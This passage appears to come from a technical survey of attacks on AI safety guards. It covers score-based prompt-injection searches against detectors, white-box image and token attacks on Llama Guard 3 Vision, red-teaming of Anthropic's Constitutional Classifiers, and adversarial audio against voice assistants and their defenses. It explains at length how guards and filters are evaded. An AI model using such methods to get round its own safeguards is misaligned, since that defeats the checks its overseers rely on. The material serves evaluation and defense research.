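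This test doesn't need harmful content. Inan and colleagues designed their guard to let users customize the task, so a tester could try a harmless category, such as answers that mention elephants. The result would show whether the attack method works, but the guard may be more robust on the categories it was trained to recognize.

### Four text filters attacked through their scores

Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors without using gradients. Their search for prompt injections used each detector's confidence score and verdict, as well as the agent's response. Three of the detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard) are small public classifiers fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product.

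| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template / search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template / search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues describe the success rate against the first three detectors as above 90% in the text, although two of the rates are exactly 90%. The 81% success rate against Protect AI on GPT-5 Mini is higher than the rate with no detector partly because they excluded tasks that this detector makes impossible for the attacker.

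PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard had little effect on ordinary tasks or on the attacks, including the fixed template. A detector can always block more attacks by flagging more text, so an attack success rate means little without the false-positive rate. Nasr and colleagues doubt that some filters would keep their modest robustness if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that designers report how many attacks a detector catches when it flags 1% of normal inputs.

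The false alarms are hard to avoid because many successful injections resembled ordinary office notes, with no obvious attempt to override the user. A detector that blocked them would also block many legitimate notes.

Confidence scores make the search easier, and anyone can get them for a public detector by running a copy. A proprietary service may hide them, so the 90% success rate against Model Armor could overstate what an attacker with less feedback would achieve. However, participants in the red-teaming competition did not know which defenses were in place, and they still produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors. Hiding the scores would therefore slow attackers down but would not make a weak detector robust.

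Nasr and colleagues also report getting past combinations of guardrails, but their tables cover only single detectors. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### An image guard tested by its developers

Meta published white-box attacks on its own image guard when it released the model. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter VLM to classify either a prompt with an image or a prompt, image and answer together. They ran PGD on the images in 100 harmful conversations to raise the probability that the guard would output "safe". On another 100 conversations without images, they used a gradient-based attack that adds an optimized string of tokens to the text. Nasr and colleagues later ran the same attack against RPO.

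In every test the attacker had the guard's weights, and in the tests on answers the attacker also knew the harmful answer in advance. The tests differ in what the attacker could change.

| What the attacker can change | What the guard classifies | Harmful cases passed, no attack | Harmful cases passed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, up to 8/255 per color value | Prompt | 21% | 70% |
| Image, no limit | Prompt | 21% | 82% |
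| Image, up to 8/255 per color value | Answer | 6% | 22% |
| Image, no limit | Answer | 6% | 27% |
| User's text | Prompt | 4% | 72% |
| User's text | Answer | 16% | 30% |
| The model's answer | Answer | 16% | 75% |

The guard was much harder to fool when it could read the harmful answer, probably because an attacker who controls only the prompt cannot hide what the answer contains. The attack in the last row defeats that protection, but an attacker would have to make the VLM write the optimized string after its harmful answer. Chi and colleagues recommend checking both prompts and answers.

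They call these results a reasonable upper bound on the guard's weakness in practice. That is fair given how much the attacker knows, but a stronger search could do better. PGD ran for at most 100 steps of size 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step is more than three times the smaller budget, so under that budget a pixel can only jump between the two ends of its allowed range. The text attack tried 64 candidates per step for up to 100 steps, so it tested at most 6,400 candidates, compared with 256,000 in the standard version. The low rates in the middle of the table are the most likely to rise under a better attack.

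An attack that can change an image without limit is normally expected to succeed every time. That expectation can't serve as a check here, because the harmful text or answer remains even if the attacker replaces the image.

The guard also makes mistakes on unaltered inputs. On Meta's internal test set, it missed 38% of harmful prompts and 8% of harmful answers, and it flagged 5.2% of harmless prompts and 1.6% of harmless answers. Prompts are harder partly because they can be ambiguous. If a user sends a photo of several objects and asks how to buy "this", the right decision depends on which object the user means.

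None of the attacks included a VLM behind the guard, so the 70% and 82% are pass rates for the guard alone. An image optimized to pass the guard may not make the VLM comply. The guard also rescales every image into four tiles of 560 × 560 pixels, and a VLM that resizes images differently would receive a slightly different perturbation.

### Why pass rates do not multiply

Suppose 60% of a set of attempts would defeat a model on its own, and 20% of the same attempts pass its guard. Multiplying the two gives a 12% success rate against the combined system, but this assumes that passing the guard and defeating the model are independent. The real rate can be anywhere from 0%, if every attempt that passes the guard is too vague to be useful, to 20%, if every attempt that passes also defeats the model.

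An attacker can reuse and vary attempts that work and drop the rest, instead of drawing attempts at random. Optimizing the combined objective also searches directly for inputs that get past both guards, so a rate measured on a fixed set of inputs is weak evidence of how often the optimized attack will succeed.

Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. Two guards trained on the same data, or built from the same base model, are likely to share blind spots. A guard and a VLM that share a vision encoder could also respond similarly to an image perturbation. A study of layered safeguards presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 found that attackers who adapt to the layers can get past all of them.

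### Why the refusal should not name the component

An attacker benefits from knowing which layer stopped an attempt. Suppose an attack has three adjustable parts, one each for the input guard, the model and the output guard, and a random choice for each part works one time in a hundred. If every failure produces the same refusal, the attacker needs all three parts to work at once, which takes about a million attempts on average. If the refusal identifies the layer, the attacker can find a part that passes the input guard, keep it, and then work on the next, which takes about 300 attempts in total. The parts of a real attack are less independent, since a change that gets past one layer can make the attack fail at another, but knowing which layer stopped an attempt still lets the attacker split the search into easier steps.

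Even if all components return the same refusal message, timing can show which one refused. An input guard can refuse before the model writes anything, while an output guard that checks text as it appears may cut off a half-finished answer. A system can hide this difference by holding back the whole answer until the check is finished, but every user then has to wait.

Hiding which component blocked an attempt slows down an attacker who can only query the live service. It doesn't help much if the guard is public, since the attacker can test against it privately. An evaluation should therefore give the tester the full log of which component blocked each attempt, and separately report results for an attacker without the log.

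### Constitutional Classifiers: what long red-teaming broke

The best-documented evidence that guards can withstand determined attackers comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for inputs and one for outputs on synthetic examples, which a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier scores the answer at each token and can stop it partway through.

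Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. The test covered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people and estimate that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants knew the system's architecture. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

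The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It reduced the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. But red-teamers had not tried to break this later version, so the evidence for its robustness came from a fixed set of attacks.

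One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the bug.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts with layers added one at a time.

| Protection | Attack success on the sampled prompts |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
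| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The 16% is low for a model with no protection. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, often so much that the prompts no longer asked for anything harmful. An attacker can lose much of the original request when rewriting it to get past a guard.

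*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious jailbreaks of an earlier Anthropic system that had separate input and output classifiers. A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight and took an average of 27 hours to find. Some attacks scattered a request across harmless-looking material, and others made the model word its answers so that they looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't also see the question. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

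Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To save compute, they then put a check that uses less of it in front of the classifier.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Compute, first system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
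| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in compute are large and well supported, but the robustness ranking is less certain. At the first system's rate of discovery, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the bounty rules and questions changed. For the final version, the 1,736 hours of red-teaming without a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions are more informative than the rate per query. The program found no such jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

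The final version begins with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations and needs very little extra compute. The system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier and combines the two scores. On stored jailbreak attempts, the predictions of the probe and the separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. This fits the finding that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, since layers should add more protection when their errors overlap less.

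In a cascade, the second stage checks only what the first escalates, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose the first-stage probe fails to escalate 2% of attacks and the second stage clears 5% of the rest. Then 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.9%, get through. If both stages checked every input and either could block it, only 0.1% would get through, assuming the same error rates and independent errors. The first stage of a cascade therefore has to be very sensitive, which is practical because a false alarm there only uses some extra computing.

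The probe resembles the detector in Carlini and Wagner's study that read a classifier's internal layers. A white-box attack evaded that detector with a perturbation only 34% larger on average. Anthropic could run the same kind of attack on its probe, but the red-teamers did not have the weights and worked by sending prompts.

There is little evidence on how well the classifiers stop attacks through images. Participants in the 2025 program reported trying to hide requests as text in images, but the main results do not count those attempts separately. The main experiments in both Anthropic papers used human red-teaming and stored jailbreaks, and did not optimize pixels against the classifiers. They are good evidence that a well-funded guard can make jailbreaks slow and difficult for people who work by writing prompts. To measure how well the classifiers resist an attacker who controls the image,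 Anthropic would need to run an attack like the one Chi and colleagues used on Llama Guard 3 Vision, extended to the complete system.

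## Voice assistants that transcribe speech first

An unmodified text guard can protect a voice assistant that transcribes speech first. In this design, called a cascade, a speech recognizer writes a transcript, a text filter checks it, a language model answers it, and a synthesizer reads the answer aloud. Only the transcript reaches the language model, so altering the sound affects the answer only if it changes the transcript.

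Other assistants use a direct-audio model, which has no transcript. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) built several by connecting an audio encoder to an open language model. The encoder converts a recording into lists of numbers that go straight into the language model, much as a VLM's image encoder does with a picture. Every step from the sound to the probabilities of the answer's tokens is differentiable, so a tester can run PGD on the recording with a loss on the answer itself. This isn't directly possible in a cascade, because gradients can't pass through the transcript.

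### Who gains from altering the sound

A user who wants to jailbreak a cascade has little reason to perturb a recording, because speaking the request clearly produces the same transcript. An exception is an attack that needs unpronounceable text, such as the optimized token strings used against Llama Guard 3 Vision. A perturbation might make the recognizer output such a string, but not characters outside its alphabet.

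Audio perturbations are more useful to an outside attacker than to the user. In an attack resembling prompt injection, the attacker could hide a command in a song or video so that the recognizer transcribes it while people nearby notice nothing unusual.

OCR filters may miss text that the protected model can read. The cascade also avoids this weakness, because its filter and language model receive the same transcript. It loses this advantage if a company runs the filter on a second recognizer's output. As with OCR, a misspelled transcript can still get past a keyword list.

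### Where the gradient stops

| Step | Usable gradient? | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Audio compression during a call or upload | No | Use BPDA with the identity |
| Conversion of sound into frequency features | Yes | Differentiate through it |
| Recognizer's neural network | Yes | Compute the loss for a chosen transcript |
| Decoding into words | No | Fix the transcript in advance |
| Text filter | Not from its verdict | Submit the chosen transcript as text |
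| Language model | Not back through the transcript | Type candidate transcripts and compare the answers |

Many recognizers use the same CTC rule as OCR engines, applied to short slices of time (frames) instead of strips of an image. The probability $P(\tau)$ of a chosen transcript τ therefore has a gradient even though the decoded text does not. CTC produces at most one character per frame, so a short recording cannot contain a long command.

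Because the assistant transcribes speech first, a tester can split the attack into two parts. The tester first finds words that pass the filter and produce the desired answer, then finds a sound that the recognizer transcribes as those words. The first part needs no audio, just as a tester can study ECSO's last step by typing captions.

### Early attacks on recognizers

Attacks on the second problem are older than today's voice assistants. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) reviews several. *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) produced garbled sounds that recognizers accepted as commands and people heard as noise. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner backpropagated the CTC loss through Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a neural recognizer, and its feature computation. Each of their attacks produced the target phrase without changing any audio sample by more than 100 on a scale that runs to 32,768.

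Qin and colleagues (2019) hid the perturbation beneath louder sounds that mask it, confirmed that listeners found it hard to notice, and reported 100% success on Google's Lingvo recognizer. Another 2019 attack computed a single perturbation that garbles the transcript of almost any speech it is added to. That attack can run in real time, but an attacker who wants a particular phrase has to optimize a separate perturbation for each recording.

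These results show that an attacker with the recognizer's weights can often choose the transcript, but they don't cover the filter and language model that then process it.

### An end-to-end test with a harmless sentence

A tester can start with a recording of "What is the weather like on Sunday?" and the target transcript "set a timer for ten minutes". The tester first enters the target as text into the filter and language model to confirm that the assistant sets the timer. To test the filter as well, the tester can add "timer" to the filter's blocklist and search for another wording, such as "count down ten minutes".

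With a transcript τ that works, the tester looks for a perturbation δ of the recording $x$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[-\log P\big(\tau \mid D(K_c(x+\delta))\big)\Big]$$

$K_c$ is the compression with randomly chosen settings $c$, and $D$ is any front-end defense that changes the sound. If $D$ is random, the average also covers its random draws (EOT). If the defense detects attacks instead of cleaning the recording, the attack needs an additional loss term.

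The tester then saves the result as an ordinary audio file and plays it to the complete assistant. Suppose 70 of 100 recordings produce the exact target transcript and 20 produce it with a small error. If the assistant sets the timer for all 70 exact transcripts and 12 of the 20 with errors, the attack success rate is 82%, while counting only exact matches would give 70%. The tester should record the transcript, the filter's decision and the final action for each attempt, to identify which component stopped a failed attack.

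Several controls make the result easier to interpret. The original recording should not set a timer, with or without added random noise as loud as the perturbation. A plain recording of the target sentence should set one almost every time. People should also transcribe the attacked recordings, since the perturbation is usually meant to hide the command from listeners.

### WaveGuard: comparing two transcripts

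WaveGuard detects attacks on recognizers by looking for unstable transcripts. It transcribes the recording $x$, applies a transformation $g$ to the sound, transcribes the result, and flags the recording if

$$\mathrm{CER}\big(C(x),\,C(g(x))\big) > t$$

$C$ is the recognizer, and CER is the number of character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. In one example, the recognizer transcribed the untransformed audio as the attacker's two-word phrase, but after most of the transformations it transcribed the speaker's real words, "this is no place for you".

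Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. Three are simple: rounding each sample to 6 bits, lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, and weakening very low and very high frequencies. The other two reduce speech to features that matter to the human ear or voice and rebuild the sound from them. One uses a mel spectrogram, which records the energy in frequency bands spaced according to human hearing. The other uses linear predictive coding (LPC), which models the speaker's vocal tract as a filter.

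All five transformations gave a detection accuracy of at least 95% against existing attacks that aimed for a chosen phrase, and 83% to 92% against the perturbation that garbles any speech. These were static tests, and Hussain and colleagues note that the results guarantee nothing against an attacker who knows about WaveGuard.

Their adaptive attack asks for the target phrase in both transcripts. If $\ell$ is the CTC loss, it minimizes

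$$\ell(x+\delta,\ \tau)+\ell(g(x+\delta),\ \tau)$$

BPDA with the identity function as its approximation worked for rounding and filtering but failed for the mel and LPC transformations, probably because the audio they rebuild no longer matches the original sample by sample. Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of those two transformations and of the sampling-rate change.

| Transformation | Budget (of 32,768) | Typical peak of the perturbation relative to the speech | Target phrase from original sound | Target phrase after transformation | Detection accuracy |
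|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 2% | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Rounding | 500 | 1.5% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Filtering | 500 | 0.6% | 91% | 72% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | 3% | 34% | 0% | 95.5% |
| LPC | 500 | 3% | 43% | 0% | 86% |
| Mel spectrogram | 1,000 | 7% | 53% | 0% | 84% |
| LPC | 1,000 | 7% | 72% | 0% | 72.5% |
| Mel spectrogram | 4,000 | 18% | 100% | 31% | 50% |
| LPC | 4,000 | 15% | 100% | 73% | 50% |

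The adaptive attack broke the three simple transformations with fairly quiet perturbations. Breaking the other two took perturbations more than six times as large, which Hussain and colleagues describe as audible. Even then, only 31% of the transformed recordings gave the exact target phrase for the mel version, but it still failed as a detector because an attacker only needs two transcripts similar enough to stay under the threshold.

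The results at a budget of 500 are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear to be. Without a defense, the attack always produced the target phrase, with an average perturbation of only 81. With the mel term added, it produced the phrase from the original sound only 34% of the time, despite a budget six times that size. Either the two goals conflict or the gradient through the rebuilt sound is poor, and the table doesn't show which. Longer runs and different weights for the two losses would help separate these two explanations.

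The detection accuracy includes recordings on which the attack failed. At a budget of 500, at most 34% of recordings can both produce the target phrase and pass the mel version undetected, and the true share is probably much lower.

Hussain and colleagues argue, as Sun and colleagues do for text from VLMs, that controlling a whole sentence is harder than controlling one label. In their tests, though, only the transformations that rebuild the sound were much harder to attack. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) claim that their attack bypasses compression-based defenses, including WaveGuard, "by construction". But they tested whether the attack survives compression, whereas WaveGuard compares transcripts, and their targets were direct-audio models.

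WaveGuard can't detect a plainly spoken command, since the original and transformed recordings produce the same transcript. It also requires a second transcription of every recording. The transformation takes at most 0.8 seconds on a CPU, compared with 2.5 seconds for one DeepSpeech transcription.

### AudioPure: diffusion on the waveform

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted diffusion purification to sound in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. Their defense, AudioPure, purifies the recording with a diffusion model trained on raw audio and passes the result to an existing classifier. AudioPure normally uses only the first three of the 200 diffusion steps.

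Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on a classifier that identifies which of the ten digits is spoken in a recording, a much simpler task than transcription. They say the method also applies to speech recognition, but they didn't test that.

The adaptive attack ran PGD with gradients through AudioPure's purifier and could change each audio sample by at most 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. AudioPure classified 97% of clean recordings correctly. After 100 attack steps its accuracy was 84%, compared with 71% for adversarial training and 1% for the undefended classifier. When the attack limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, AudioPure stayed at 84% and adversarial training fell to 65%. Averaging over more random draws barely changed AudioPure's accuracy. A black-box attack that used only queries was weaker, leaving accuracy at 86%.

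The same approach did much worse on spectrograms, where it used a diffusion model designed for images. Accuracy under the Euclidean budget was only 49%. Wu and colleagues suggest the purifier does worse because a spectrogram contains less information than the raw waveform.

The 84% figure depends on gradients from the adjoint method, which had made DiffPure look much stronger than it was. Memory is much less of an obstacle here than it was for DiffPure because there are only three denoising steps, so a tester could compute the exact gradient by ordinary backpropagation.

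Wu and colleagues' results show one of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. The table shows accuracy after ten attack steps for different budgets and numbers of diffusion steps.

| Attack budget | No purifier | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
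| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

With ten diffusion steps, an attacker with eight times the budget gained only four points. This may be partly because so much noise damages the speech itself, so the errors at the smallest budget come from that damage and not from the attack. But a budget eight times larger should still give an attacker a clear advantage. The small gain suggests that the attack missed perturbations available to it, possibly because ten steps were too few.

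As with DiffPure, the noise does not fully mask the perturbation. With Wu and colleagues' noise schedule for their spectrogram model, three steps add noise with a standard deviation about 12 times the perturbation budget. But a one-second recording has 16,000 samples, and across all of them the clean and attacked versions are still about ten standard deviations apart, roughly the same as for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

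AudioPure's figures are best read as upper bounds on its accuracy for spoken digits. The defense could be stronger or weaker in front of a cascade's speech recognizer. The attacker's task would be harder, because they would have to make the recognizer output a whole chosen sentence instead of any wrong digit. But the purifier would also have to preserve ordinary speech well enough for the recognizer to transcribe it.

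### Added noise against attacks on direct-audio models

Peri and colleagues tested a simpler front end that adds random noise to the recording. They attacked direct-audio models with PGD to make each model begin its answer to a harmful spoken question by agreeing to help. The perturbations had about a millionth of the energy of the speech and succeeded more than 90% of the time on all four models.

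The attack succeeded 90.9% of the time on one of these models without a defense. Adding noise 60 decibels below the speech, with about a millionth of its energy, cut the rate to 8.1%, and noise 24 decibels below the speech cut it to 2.5%. The attacker in this test had the model's gradients but did not know about the noise. When Peri and colleagues repeated the attack with an attacker who knew about the noise, it succeeded 68.2% of the time against noise 24 decibels below the speech.

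The informed attacker had to use a much louder perturbation, with about a tenth of the energy of the speech and 25 times the energy of the defense's noise. The defense therefore made the attack easier to notice, which helps if the attacker is hiding the sound from someone else. It helps much less if the attacker is a user alone with the assistant.

The 68.2% success rate could be too low because the attack ran for at most 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that a longer one might succeed more often. They describe a larger step size for the informed attacker but don't mention averaging over noise draws, which might also have strengthened the attack. The rate could be too high because the attack stops at the first harmful answer, so a single lucky draw of noise can count as a success.

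The noise also made the models less helpful. One model's score on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 69% with noise 30 decibels below the speech.

These success rates don't carry over to a cascade. The attack uses the language model's audio input to push it toward an agreeable first sentence, and the language model in a cascade has no audio input. If the same perturbed question went through a recognizer, the language model would receive it as plain text, along with the text filter's decision. Adding noise could still protect the recognizer from perturbations, but Peri and colleagues' experiments don't measure that.

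### Attacks that survive compression

Phone calls, voice messages and uploads usually pass through a codec, software that compresses sound by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. Earlier studies treated this compression as a defense. Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found that EnCodec, a neural-network codec, almost completely stopped their attack on direct-audio models.

Roh and colleagues used codecs in two places to build an attack that survives compression. They perturb the recording in EnCodec's internal representation instead of changing the waveform directly, and EnCodec's decoder turns the result back into sound. They also put a second codec, Opus, inside the optimization. Opus is non-differentiable, so they use BPDA with the identity:

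$$C_b(x)=\text{stop-gradient}\big(\mathrm{Opus}_b(x)-x\big)+x$$

The two copies of $x$ cancel, leaving the real compressed sound, while the gradient computation treats the bracketed difference as a constant. Each compression step uses one of five bitrates from 16 to 128 kilobits per second, chosen at random. The first 30% of the optimization skips compression, and the rest alternates between compressed and uncompressed steps.

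Roh and colleagues used 40 music recordings to test the effect of the Opus step on Qwen2-Audio, an open direct-audio model. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen sentence word for word.

| Sound given to the model | Opus step included | Opus step left out |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 97.5% | 100% |
| Opus at 32 kilobits per second or less | Up to 60% | 0% |
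| AAC-LC at 64 kilobits per second | 47.5% | 15% |

The step barely reduced the attack's success on uncompressed sound, and it determined whether the attack succeeded at low bitrates. It also helped against AAC-LC, a codec that the optimization never used. In another test of 50 speech recordings, the attack succeeded 80% of the time after Opus at 64 kilobits per second and 74% after MP3 at the same bitrate, although the optimization had not used MP3 either. After AAC-LC, it succeeded only 2% of the time. In the same AAC-LC test, the attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-Omni 54% to 66% of the time, so how well a codec protects depends on the model behind it.

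An attack that perturbed the waveform directly, with the same Opus step and about the same overall distortion, never succeeded on more than 26% of the speech recordings. Roh and colleagues attribute the gap to frequency. EnCodec's decoder puts 88% of the perturbation's energy below 4 kilohertz, where codecs keep the most detail, compared with 70% for the waveform attack. This explanation fits the lowest bitrates best. At higher bitrates, the waveform attack's success rose only from 24% at 64 kilobits per second to 26% at 192, so something other than compression probably limited it. Peri and colleagues' much quieter waveform attacks succeeded over 90% of the time on other models without compression, so Roh and colleagues' waveform attack may have been poorly optimized.

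The perturbations in Roh and colleagues' study were also loud. In the speech comparison, the perturbation had about a quarter of the recording's energy, and in one music test it averaged more energy than the music. The speech stayed intelligible, but a listener would probably notice the distortion. The results show that compression alone is not a reliable defense for direct-audio models, but they do not show that an attacker can hide a command in a recording that sounds normal.

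A tester can use the Opus step on a cascade by replacing the loss on the model's answer with the CTC loss for a target transcript. The tester would have to measure the success rates again, because Roh and colleagues forced a sentence directly into the model's output. Their perturbations did not transfer even between the three direct-audio models they tested.

### Sound played through the air

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone alter a recording more than a good codec does. The room adds echoes, which are delayed and weakened copies of the sound. If $h(k)$ is the strength of the echo that arrives $k$ samples late, the microphone records

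$$y(n)=\sum_{k} h(k)\,x(n-k)+\text{noise}$$

This sum has an exact gradient, so a tester doesn't need to approximate one for the echoes and can average the loss over many simulated rooms. Without that averaging, the optimization fits a single precise waveform that no microphone will record.

Qin and colleagues trained a version of their attack on simulated rooms. When Hussain and colleagues reproduced it, it produced the target phrase on 47% of recordings, compared with 100% for the version without simulated rooms. It also did little to evade WaveGuard, which still had a detection accuracy of at least 95%. A perturbation trained on rooms won't necessarily survive a change in sampling rate or a rebuilt spectrogram, so a tester also has to include the defense's own transformation in training.

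Hussain and colleagues report in their review that attacks hidden in music have also worked on commercial voice devices through real loudspeakers, but success depended on the volume, the distance and the brand of speaker. In 2025, Sadasivan and colleagues played attacks through the air against models that process audio directly. Whether those attacks worked depended on augmentation, meaning random distortions applied to the sound during optimization. This finding is also a good guide for testing a cascade's speech recognizer because it concerns how to prepare the sound, but the reported success rates are for models that don't use a transcript.

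Roh and colleagues sent their attacks to the models as digital files, without playing them in a room. A cascade in a smart speaker may face distortion from both the room where it records the sound and the compression it may apply before sending the recording to a recognizer elsewhere. A test of such a product should therefore use a random room and a random bitrate at every step of the attack, then score the finished recordings by playing them to the real device.
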